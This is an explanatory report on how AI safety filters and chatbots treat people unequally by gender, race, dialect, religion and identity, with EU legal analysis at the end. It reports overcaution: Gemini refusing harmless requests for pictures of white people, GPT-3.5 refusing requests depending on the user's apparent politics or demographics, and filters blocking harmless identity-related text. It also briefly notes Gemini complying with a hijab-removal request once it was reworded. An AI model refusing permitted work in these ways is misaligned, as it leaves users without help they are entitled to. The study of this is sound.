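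These results are for photographs, but the checker is meant to screen generated pictures. Qu and colleagues found that generated pictures differ from photographs in quality, style and layout, and that some classifiers trained only on photographs do worse on them. The gender gap on Stable Diffusion's own output could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between 5.5% and 4.1% found for photographs.

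### The Guardian's test of "racy" scores

Journalists at The Guardian found similar differences in commercial tools in 2023. They ran hundreds of pictures through services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in addition to the photographs of Gianluca Mauro with and without a bra. In one comparison, Microsoft's tool gave a "racy" score of 96% to a picture of two women in underwear and 14% to a picture of two men in underwear.

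Medical pictures also scored high. Google's tool gave its highest raciness rating to a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that shows how to do a breast exam. Amazon's tool labeled it "explicit nudity," and Microsoft's rated it sexually explicit with 82% confidence. A health service that relied on any of these tools might block pictures that its patients need.

The companies gave different answers:

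- Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women.
- Google said it was continuing to improve its classifiers.
- Amazon said that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't decide what is appropriate.

The Guardian's examples can't refute Microsoft's claim, because journalists who look for striking cases don't measure an error rate. The article also gives no figures from Microsoft to support it. Amazon's answer is true of the service itself, but a customer can block every picture with a certain label without asking a moderator.

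It is also unclear how often such scores limited what people saw. Mauro posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the picture of the women got eight views and the picture of the men got 655. This was only one pair of posts, and LinkedIn did not confirm that a racy score had caused the difference.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested to The Guardian that the people who labeled the training pictures were probably straight men, who might see a man working out as fit and a woman working out as racy. Labelers' backgrounds do seem to affect their ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate the harmfulness of generated images. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women were more likely than men to give the higher score (probability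 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference), and Black raters were more likely than white raters to do so (0.57).

These differences are modest, especially since the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. The study measured harm, so it doesn't show that men find pictures of women racier. It does suggest that a company could get a somewhat different filter by hiring different people to label the same pictures.

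### How one filter can inherit another's bias

A new filter can pick up bias if its developer trains it with a biased score. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes such a case, a classifier built to block racy pictures from the image generator. OpenAI first labeled each training picture by whether its prompt was safe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. The company then corrected the labels with a racy score from a Microsoft image-analysis service, probably the one The Guardian had tested.

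OpenAI's staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a better threshold for Microsoft's score. On one test set, this correction reduced the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall stayed at about 87%. But these figures cover women and men together. If Microsoft's score was too high for women, a single threshold could have removed many wrong labels and still passed some of the bias on to OpenAI's classifier.

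The image generator can add to the problem. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes generated suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, particularly pictures of women. One such prompt was for the face of a shocked woman called Sarah. Even an unbiased filter would then block more pictures of women, and users who had asked for nothing sexual would be refused.

OpenAI's remedy, when the classifier flagged a picture, was to send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 and steer the new picture away from whatever the classifier labeled racy. This is usually better for the user than a refusal. But if the classifier is biased, users may receive pictures of women in more modest clothes or poses than they asked for, without any sign that a filter was involved.

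### Filters on generated pictures

Hao and colleagues at Google reported how often a hypothetical filter would block generated pictures. It would have blocked more pictures of feminine-presenting people when the prompt didn't name a gender, but more pictures from the male prompts in matched pairs. Across all prompts that named one gender, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.6% for feminine-presenting people and 3.7% for masculine-presenting people.

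These figures are the shares of pictures that were blocked, not false positive rates. A sexual score of about 0.09 out of 1 was enough for a block, so many of the blocked pictures were probably harmless. The researchers describe the results for prompts that named a gender as equal within a margin of 1%. That is generous for the matched pairs, where the rate for male prompts was twice the rate for female prompts.

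No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often a major AI company's current image filter wrongly blocks people of different genders, races or ages. A few studies come close, including *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), which ran a free nudity detector from 2018 on pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion and compared how often it flagged women and men of three races. But the women in these pictures more often had bare shoulders or visible cleavage, so a higher rate for women could come from the generator, the detector or both.

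*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined about 40,000 pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share generated images. The site had rated 85% of the pictures of women and 74% of the pictures of men above its mildest level. These ratings come from Amazon's Rekognition, other classifiers and human reviewers, so the gap reflects both what users chose to make and any errors in the ratings.

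Gender labels assigned by software can also distort such comparisons. Doh and colleagues tested three gender classifiers on faces that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from plain prompts such as "Black woman." Two classifiers labeled only 58.5% of the Black women as women, while the third labeled 99.5% correctly. An audit that used one of the worse classifiers would count many Black women as men, which could hide a gap between the two groups.

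Better audits could lead to better filters. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies tested in *Gender Shades* substantially reduced their error gaps afterward, especially for darker-skinned women. Outsiders can't put the same pressure on companies that make image filters without error rates for each group.

### Who is left after a filter cleans the training data

Developers also use filters to remove unwanted pictures from an image model's training data. The model is then trained on fewer pictures of some groups and may later depict them less often or less well, although no user's request is refused at this stage.

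Leu and colleagues considered all of the GCC photographs safe. If a developer had filtered them with LAION's classifier before training a model, though, women's share would have fallen from 36% to 32%.

A filter that makes no mistakes can also lower women's share of a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women, 100 of them explicit, and 500 pictures of men, 20 of them explicit. If the filter removes all the explicit pictures and nothing else, 400 pictures of women and 480 of men remain, and women's share falls from 50% to about 45%.

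OpenAI's data filters for DALL·E 3, which extended those for DALL·E 2, removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. The company thought this might be because the web contains more sexualized pictures of women, because the classifier was biased, or both. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent content and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization. OpenAI says this reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it doesn't give women's share before or after the change.

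However, the filter alone doesn't determine who appears in the final images. When users of an early version of DALL·E 3 asked for people without saying much about them, it tended to draw people who were white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider variety of people.

Filters that have nothing to do with safety can also remove images of some groups more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images used in the DataComp project. A common way to improve such data is to use CLIP to calculate how similar each image is to its caption, then keep the 30% of pairs that match best. Stable Diffusion's checker uses the same similarity calculation, but this filter removes images with low similarity rather than high.

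This filter more often removed material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already rare in the collection. A group that made up 1% of the pairs would fall to about 0.67% if the filter kept 20% of that group's pairs and 30% of all pairs. The researchers inferred who the material was about from the images, text and websites, so the group labels are estimates.

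Hong and colleagues did not audit the NSFW filter already applied to CommonPool by group, but they found that it had left in many images from sexually explicit websites. A filter can therefore miss much of its target material while also removing too many ordinary images.

### A hijab and a dress

A filter can also disadvantage a group by blocking too little. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Guardian asked four AI assistants to remove a woman's hijab from a picture. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so, and Google's Gemini removed it when asked to make her look more "western." Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't edit images, said it would not make such a change even if it could.

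According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), the journalist also asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both refused. ChatGPT said that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Grok called removing the hijab "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change."

The objection to this standard is that it treats only some kinds of exposure as serious. A picture without a hijab may violate the privacy of a woman who never shows her hair to strangers, even if it shows no more skin than most women show at work. ChatGPT's output later in the conversation included an acknowledgment of this. The same rule applies to everyone, but it better protects women who agree with its definition of what is private.

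After users had Grok undress women in photographs in January 2026, X announced a block on edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis." SmarterArticles points out that the announcement didn't mention head coverings. When a filter allows an edit that removes a head covering, the cause probably isn't a classifier error, because the filter has correctly applied a policy that forbids only nudity.

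The test was small, and the woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the assistants might have responded differently to a photograph of a real person. The assistants' explanations are weak evidence of why they refused one edit and allowed another. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that they refused only some requests to remove dresses.

But people have used AI to make such edits to pictures of real women. In September 2026, the French politician Julien Odoul posted a photograph of an unknown woman crossing a street, altered to replace her headscarf and long dress with loose hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. SmarterArticles reports that WIRED reviewed 500 of Grok's images that January and found that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added it.

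A ban on removing religious clothing would have drawbacks too. It could block a woman who wears a hijab from seeing herself with a new hairstyle. To enforce it, a filter would have to guess the person's religion, and it can't always tell a hijab from a scarf worn against the cold. In The Guardian's test, Gemini at first avoided that problem by refusing to remove clothing or head coverings from people without their consent, a reason that applies equally to a hijab, a turban and a dress. But it complied when the journalist reworded the request.

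Some tools may remove a hijab even when the user wants to keep it. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with generated hair. Checking the prompt wouldn't prevent this if the user only asked for a professional portrait, so the service would have to compare the finished picture with the upload.

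Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website Muslim Girl, is suing xAI over sexual deepfakes that removed her hijab, according to *xA deepfakes* (GRB, 2026). An ordinary rule against sexual deepfakes would cover those pictures, but not one that showed her fully dressed with her hair uncovered.

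## Whose words and requests are blocked

Researchers documented two biases in text filters years before companies attached them to chatbots. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that toxicity classifiers often flagged harmless statements such as "I'm gay." Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that people often use such identity words abusively online, so the classifiers learned to treat the words as warning signs. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a similar link between hate speech scores and features of African American English, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lost in Moderation*.

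*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Google is retiring Perspective, its toxicity-scoring service, and that platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. These models can consider more context. Newer tests still find both biases, but some filters now err in the opposite direction and let through more harmful text when it is written in a dialect or is about a demographic group.

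### The same request in six kinds of English

The most detailed recent evidence on dialect comes from prompts for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, of which 2,400 described harmless everyday scenes and 2,216 were requests for harmful pictures. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five dialects, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts. Each rewrite is a request for the same picture as the original, so comparing the two is a swap test for dialect.

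The researchers ran the prompts through three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier that blocks anything it scores above 0.5. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a stored list of harmful concepts, much as Stable Diffusion's checker does with pictures. The third filter, OpenAI's moderation model, received only the text.

| Harmless prompts blocked | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
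| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

NSFW-T was nearly three times as likely to block a harmless prompt in Chicano English as in standard English, but about half as likely to block one in Jamaican English. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

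OpenAI's model almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any dialect. It caught slightly fewer of the harmful prompts in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard English (30.0%). This small gap in protection affects the people a harmful picture might depict or upset more than the person writing the prompt. The other two filters caught more of the harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, with recall rising from 71.6% to 88.1% for NSFW-T and from 37.3% to 52.4% for LatentGuard.

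The rewriting could have changed what the prompts asked for, so Kim and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the rewritten prompts back into standard English. A third model rated how harmful each picture would be on a five-point scale, and gave the original and the back-translation the same rating in about 95% of pairs. Another evaluator judged that the content was the same in about 98% of pairs.

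Odd spelling alone does not explain why NSFW-T wrongly flags more prompts in Chicano English. To test whether the filter reacts to any unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to each standard prompt until it was about as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to CLIP. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points.

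The typo test weakens the case against the other two filters, though. Typos raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, while three of the dialects raised it by 2.7 to 4.8 points and the other two lowered it. Typos also account for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point drop in OpenAI's recall in Jamaican English.

The study's main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them. NSFW-T's score for one harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard rose from 0.05 to 0.92 when GPT-5.4 rewrote it in African American English. The new version described a "sick jump trick," so the filter may have reacted more to the slang word "sick" than to the grammar. Real speakers may use fewer dialect features when they prompt an image generator, in which case the gap would be smaller.

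Some safety tools change the picture instead of refusing the request. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to every prompt, made the picture noticeably less faithful to the prompt for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and for 40% to 50% in each of the five dialects. These included Indian English, which NSFW-T had treated almost exactly like standard English. Another tool, which steers the image away from harmful concepts as the model generates it, noticeably reduced faithfulness for fewer than 1% of prompts in any dialect. Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness with CLIP, whose scores can also change with style or layout, so some of these pictures may not have been worse.

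OpenAI's filter also caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in dialect than in the standard form of two other languages: 24.1% in Bavarian versus 31.9% in standard German, and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic versus 27.7% in standard Arabic. The researchers attribute NSFW-T's bias to training data dominated by standard English, and retraining on more balanced data greatly reduced it.

### A group's name in a harmless sentence

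Hartmann and colleagues ran the largest test of how commercial services handle identity words. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These included a swap test with about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they named. They compared each marginalized group with a majority group, such as Latino people with white people.

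Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the hate score on every service. "Gay" had a particularly large effect, raising the score by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would block a sentence that would otherwise score 0.3. Words for women and Black people had much smaller effects, and words for Latino people mostly produced lower scores than words for white people. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias against Muslims and Jews.

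A swap test can miss other sources of error. Google's service had very high false positive rates for sentences about Muslims, but swapping in the word "Muslim" didn't raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam," that the test didn't change. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews in one dataset. Only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

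Because filters depend on identity words, they also miss hate that doesn't name a group. On a dataset made up mostly of implicit hate, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9%. Training a filter to ignore words like "gay" would reduce false positives, but it wouldn't help the filter catch insults that rely on stereotypes or euphemisms.

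Proebsting and colleagues look only at harmless text that filters flag. They measure what they call speech suppression:

speech suppression = false positive rate for a group / false positive rate for the whole dataset

One study divided the share of harmless texts about a group that a filter wrongly flagged by the share of all harmless texts it wrongly flagged. If a filter wrongly flagged 6% of harmless texts about disabled people and 4% of all harmless texts, the ratio would be 1.5. The study applied this measure to nine groups and five moderation systems, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The ratio was generally above 1 for every group except straight people and Christians.

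Men and white people were among the groups with too many false positives, which suggests that the filters sometimes react to any mention of identity, not only mentions of minorities. The systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation (including heterosexuality) as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. A company that fixed only its hate category would therefore still block some harmless stories with disabled characters.

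The systems did better on the longer, more creative texts that people might ask a chatbot to write than on short social media posts. But they often flagged violence from television and film that most people would consider acceptable, such as that in PG-13 movies.

### Is OpenAI's moderation model fair?

Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased of the five in their swap test. But Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared it with Perspective and services from Google and Clarifai and found OpenAI's the least fair of the four. Their data were online comments labeled by the group each comment mentions, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

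The two studies measured different things. Achara and Chhabra's main measure was demographic parity, which compares how often a filter flags comments about two groups:

gap = | share flagged for minority group − share flagged for majority group |

For OpenAI's model, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. These are absolute values, so they don't show which group the model flagged more often. They also don't show whether the flags were wrong, because people may write more abuse about one group than another.

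The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with only comments that another classifier had labeled as negative about the group. Sexual orientation still stood out. But a negative comment isn't necessarily abusive, so this doesn't isolate the filter's mistakes either.

Google's service looked the fairest, with results close to those of a baseline that labeled comments at random, but it also flagged many more comments than the others. This makes its result less impressive, because a filter that blocked everything would have no gap between groups. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless comments in a large dataset, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's.

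Hartmann and colleagues' swap test is therefore better evidence about whether OpenAI's model penalizes a group's name. The other study shows that the model flags real comments unevenly. Both results could be true of the same model. Both studies tested models older than OpenAI's current moderation model, which might do better or worse.

When comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points and the gender gap fell to 3.5 points. A company that tested each attribute separately could miss these changes.

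In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that what counts as hate speech depends heavily on which one a platform uses. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems' results differed less for statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about class or education.

### Web sentences about women, trans people and Central Americans

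Some audits use text from the web instead of templates. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters that developers use to clean training data, along with three guardrails, which are safety filters for prompts and outputs. They gathered 72,659 sentences that at least one of the training-data filters had flagged, then measured how often the guardrails also flagged the sentences that mentioned each group.

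| Share flagged | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Nonbinary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Western Europeans | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about women more often than those about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people. But MD-Judge flagged sentences about nonbinary people less often than those about men.

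These are not false positive rates, because some of the sentences were harmful and all of them had already triggered a filter. Suppose the web contained 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the first round of filtering flagged 2,000 about group A and 500 about group B. If a guardrail then flagged 30% of the first set and 40% of the second, group B would look worse off, even though the guardrail would have flagged 600 sentences about group A and only 200 about group B.

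The result for Central Americans needs particular caution because about 99% of those sentences contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary. Many may have come from pornography or escort advertisements. That could also explain why Hartmann and colleagues found little bias against Latino people, since real sentences about different groups may differ in what they describe, while a swap test changes only the group named.

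Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence described how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin. Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial, but a student pointed out that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information.

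The 91% figure isn't an error rate for guardrail blocks in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone's views. The question was also whether to remove a document from training data, and someone might reasonably want a model to learn from a text that they wouldn't want it to produce for a child.

### Reclaimed slurs

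Reclaimed slurs caused many of the errors in Wang and Song's tests, and other filters have trouble with them too. Chance and Chang tested eight systems based on language models, plus Perspective, on 300 social media posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% used the slur in a reclaimed way.

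The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the systems and the community, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and were highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. WildGuard, a filter built for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

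Some of this disagreement arises because the community members judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, while a filter usually lacks information about the author's membership.

Explaining reclaimed language to the systems did not reliably help. Google's ShieldGemma filter improved from 0.45 to 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for identifying reclaimed uses, but largely because it gave lower scores to all the posts, including abusive ones. The explanation made the results worse for two general-purpose models. A platform that only checked whether it now blocked fewer reclaimed slurs could easily miss that its filter had become more lenient overall, rather than better at recognizing reclaimed uses.

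### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A chatbot can also respond differently to the same request depending on the information it has about the user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5. Before most of them, a simulated user introduced herself or himself briefly, for example by saying that her name was Sarah and she supported the Minnesota Vikings football team. The user then asked something the model sometimes refused to answer, such as how people cheat on tests.

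Politics had a large effect on political requests:

| Requests refused | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal position | 68% | 40% |

The model was therefore much less willing to argue for a view that the user probably rejected. This could be especially unhelpful for a liberal student who wants to understand the best arguments against gun control, or a conservative student who wants to understand the best arguments for it.

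For requests about dangerous or illegal activities, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and young users more often than older ones. It refused Asian American users more often than other ethnic groups for every type of request. These results are weaker than the political ones. Each group had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT. When the researchers compared two sets of introductions for the same racial group, refusals of dangerous or illegal requests differed significantly between the sets, so the wording of the introductions could explain some of the differences between groups.

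Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some users and answered for others, so the percentages also don't describe ordinary use. Including requests that the model always answered would have made the differences much smaller.

GPT-3.5 appears to have used football teams as a proxy for politics. It treated fans of teams with more conservative supporters more like conservative users, with a correlation of 0.42, although nobody had mentioned politics. The introductions for other groups had similar effects, and the model treated Black, female and younger users more like liberals.

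It is unclear whether these refusals came from a safety filter or from the model's training, since outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI had built the system. GPT-3.5 is also very old. But ChatGPT can remember details from earlier conversations, so a user may no longer have to introduce herself for her identity to affect an answer. To find out whether current models behave this way, researchers would have to repeat the test with introductions written by real people.

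### Gemini and pictures of white people

The best-known case of unequal refusals by race involved requests for pictures of white people. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot reported that it refused to draw white couples or families but drew Black ones when asked. It also produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers who were Black or Asian. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

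The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and had wrongly treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. He added that a user who asked for a white veterinarian with a dog should get that image.

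The tuning explains the images of soldiers, and the excessive caution explains why Gemini refused harmless requests. But caution alone doesn't explain why it would refuse to draw a white couple yet draw a Black one. Perhaps the model had learned to associate requests for images of white people with racist intent, but Google didn't say so.

Users had named a race in their prompts, so Gemini didn't need to infer one from a face. Raghavan also blamed the model's behavior, not a separate safety filter. Google didn't publish refusal rates by race, and we can't tell from users' screenshots how often Gemini refused such requests or how much the rate differed by race. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, with a newer image model.

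## When inferring race or gender is unlawful

In the European Union, a filter may usually guess a person's gender or age from a photograph if the company follows the ordinary rules on personal data. Guessing a real person's race from a face is usually unlawful there. In the United States, the answer depends on the state. Four cases help to show where the limits are:

1. A woman uploads a photograph of herself and her brother and asks for a 1980s portrait.
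2. An image model draws a dancer who doesn't exist, and a filter checks the picture.
3. A user writes a hostile post that names a town councilor, and a filter works out which group the post attacks.
4. A chatbot estimates from a user's habits that he is under 18.

The two most important EU laws here are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with information about real people, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems. Equality law separately covers how a company treats people after guessing their race or gender.

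### Guesses that count as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. The list of special categories, quoted in *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and union membership, as well as genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The list doesn't include gender or age.

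The GDPR contains no explanation for leaving gender and age out of its special categories of data. One practical reason may be that first names and dates of birth appear in so many ordinary records that nearly every customer file would otherwise contain special category data.

That is a real possibility because three rulings by the EU's highest court established that the list includes facts someone could work out from other data.

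The first, C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of interests online. Some declarations named the official's partner. The court held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied to the name.

The second, C-252/21 (2023), was about Facebook linking users' accounts with their visits to other websites and apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. Article 9 also applies if the information is about someone who doesn't use the service.

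The third ruling dealt with a pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) treats order data as health data if the medicine is probably for the customer. Customers often buy such medicines for relatives or to keep at home, so an order is weak evidence of illness. According to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the court, had proposed that data should count only if they reveal a person's health with some degree of certainty, but the court disagreed.

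If a filter explicitly labeled the woman in the first case as probably Black, these rulings leave little doubt that the label would be special category data about her, even if the classifier was only 60% confident and she was actually white.

Gender isn't on Article 9's list, but it can help reveal something that is. If a filter labeled both people in a wedding photograph "woman," the company could infer their sexual orientation, much as a reader of the Lithuanian website could. Article 9 would then probably apply to the combination.

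### Does every face reveal race?

Anyone who looks at the woman's photograph can form a view of her race, so on a literal reading of the rulings, nearly every portrait would be special category data even before a filter examined it. Baker McKenzie takes the rulings to mean that the "mere possibility" of inferring a protected characteristic is enough to make data special category. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* interprets the Lithuanian case almost as broadly, as covering any information that may reveal racial or ethnic origin.

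EU data protection authorities took a narrower view in their January 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. They said that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but that Article 9 applies once somebody processes footage to deduce such facts. By that standard, Article 9 would cover a nudity filter that outputs "Black woman" but probably not one that outputs only "block" or "allow". The narrower view makes more sense for photographs, since the broad one would restrict almost every service that stores them. But the guidelines are older than all three rulings, none of which was about photographs.

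Hidden inference is even harder to judge. Researchers might be able to train a probe to predict people's race from the numbers inside a nudity filter, even though the filter never outputs race and nobody at the company learns it. The rulings don't settle whether such a filter "reveals" race.

A photograph also counts as biometric data under Article 9, but only when a company uses technical processing to identify someone uniquely. Matching a selfie with a passport picture meets that condition, while storing a portrait or estimating its subject's gender doesn't. Persona, which handles ChatGPT users' appeals, is therefore probably processing special category data if it compares a selfie with an ID, although the age it reports to OpenAI isn't special category data.

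### Which exceptions could a filter use?

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. The woman could consent to a filter inferring her race if the company told her clearly what it was doing and why. But she couldn't consent for her brother, and an AI service has no practical way to ask everyone who appears in an upload.

Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Court of Justice reads it strictly and requires that the person deliberately chose to make the data available to an unlimited audience, so uploading a portrait to a private chat wouldn't qualify.

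This exception matters more for the councilor. Suppose the poster tells her to "go back to her mosque." A filter that records the target as Muslim has linked a religion to a named person, and under the rulings this is true even if she is actually Catholic. The exception may apply if she has publicly described herself as Muslim, but it can't apply just because the poster called her one.

A third exception allows processing in the substantial public interest, but only on the basis of an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A platform might argue that hate speech laws provide this basis. It would be strange if EU law expected platforms to deal with unlawful abuse but forbade them to recognize whom it attacks. Even so, a company could reduce the legal risk by having the filter output only "hateful" and not store the councilor's supposed religion. A post insulting Norwegians in general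 would raise less difficulty, because it wouldn't link a nationality to a particular person and nationality isn't on the Article 9 list.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed another exception, for special category data that ends up in AI training data or models despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. That exception wouldn't cover a filter built to infer race, because its developer would be inferring it deliberately. The legislation the EU adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act but left the GDPR unchanged.

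### Gender and age under the ordinary rules

A company that infers gender or age still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. If it relies on its "legitimate interests," it must show, among other things, that it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose just as well by less intrusive means. It must also limit the data to what the purpose requires.

Gender is relevant to the purpose of a filter that enforces a ban on female nipples, but a platform that only wants to keep out explicit pictures has a much weaker case for also labeling faces as male or female, which NudeNet can do.

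Age estimates have a stronger justification, since children merit special protection under the GDPR. But the Facebook ruling doesn't settle how far this justifies collecting data. Germany's courts had asked whether a user being a minor could count as a legitimate interest, and the Court of Justice of the European Union declined to rule because the question came without any explanation.

The data behind an age estimate may cause more legal trouble than the estimate itself. ChatGPT's age prediction considers the general topics a person discusses, and the underlying conversations might mention a pregnancy or a Ramadan fast. In the Facebook case, the court held that Article 9 covers a whole data set if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection. A company could reply that it needs the conversations to provide the chatbot and that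 its age model uses only broad labels such as "homework." It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, but it would be a better defense than arguing that age isn't on Article 9's list.

### The AI Act's ban, condition by condition

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has banned certain systems that sort people by their biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold for it to apply. The table applies these conditions to three filters. Its answers are interpretations, and the guidelines aren't binding.

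| Condition | Filter that outputs race from faces | Nudity detector that outputs gender | Text filter that names the group attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses the AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is a biometric categorization system | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| It categorizes individual people | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| It relies on their biometric data | Yes | Probably | No |
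| It aims to infer a listed characteristic | Yes | No | Sometimes |

The listed characteristics are race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. The ban therefore does not cover a detector that infers only gender or age, or the chatbot that estimates its user's age.

The AI Act defines "biometric data" more broadly than the GDPR does. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, gives the definition as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The data don't have to identify the person uniquely, so a face classifier that never tries to identify anyone can still meet this condition.

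The definition requires a real person, so a filter could sort pictures of the invented dancer by race without breaking the ban. Article 9 wouldn't apply to her either. The ban and Article 9 could both apply if the picture recognizably showed a real dancer. The request for the picture is still the user's personal data, and a prompt such as "draw a dancer at a temple like mine" may reveal the user's religion.

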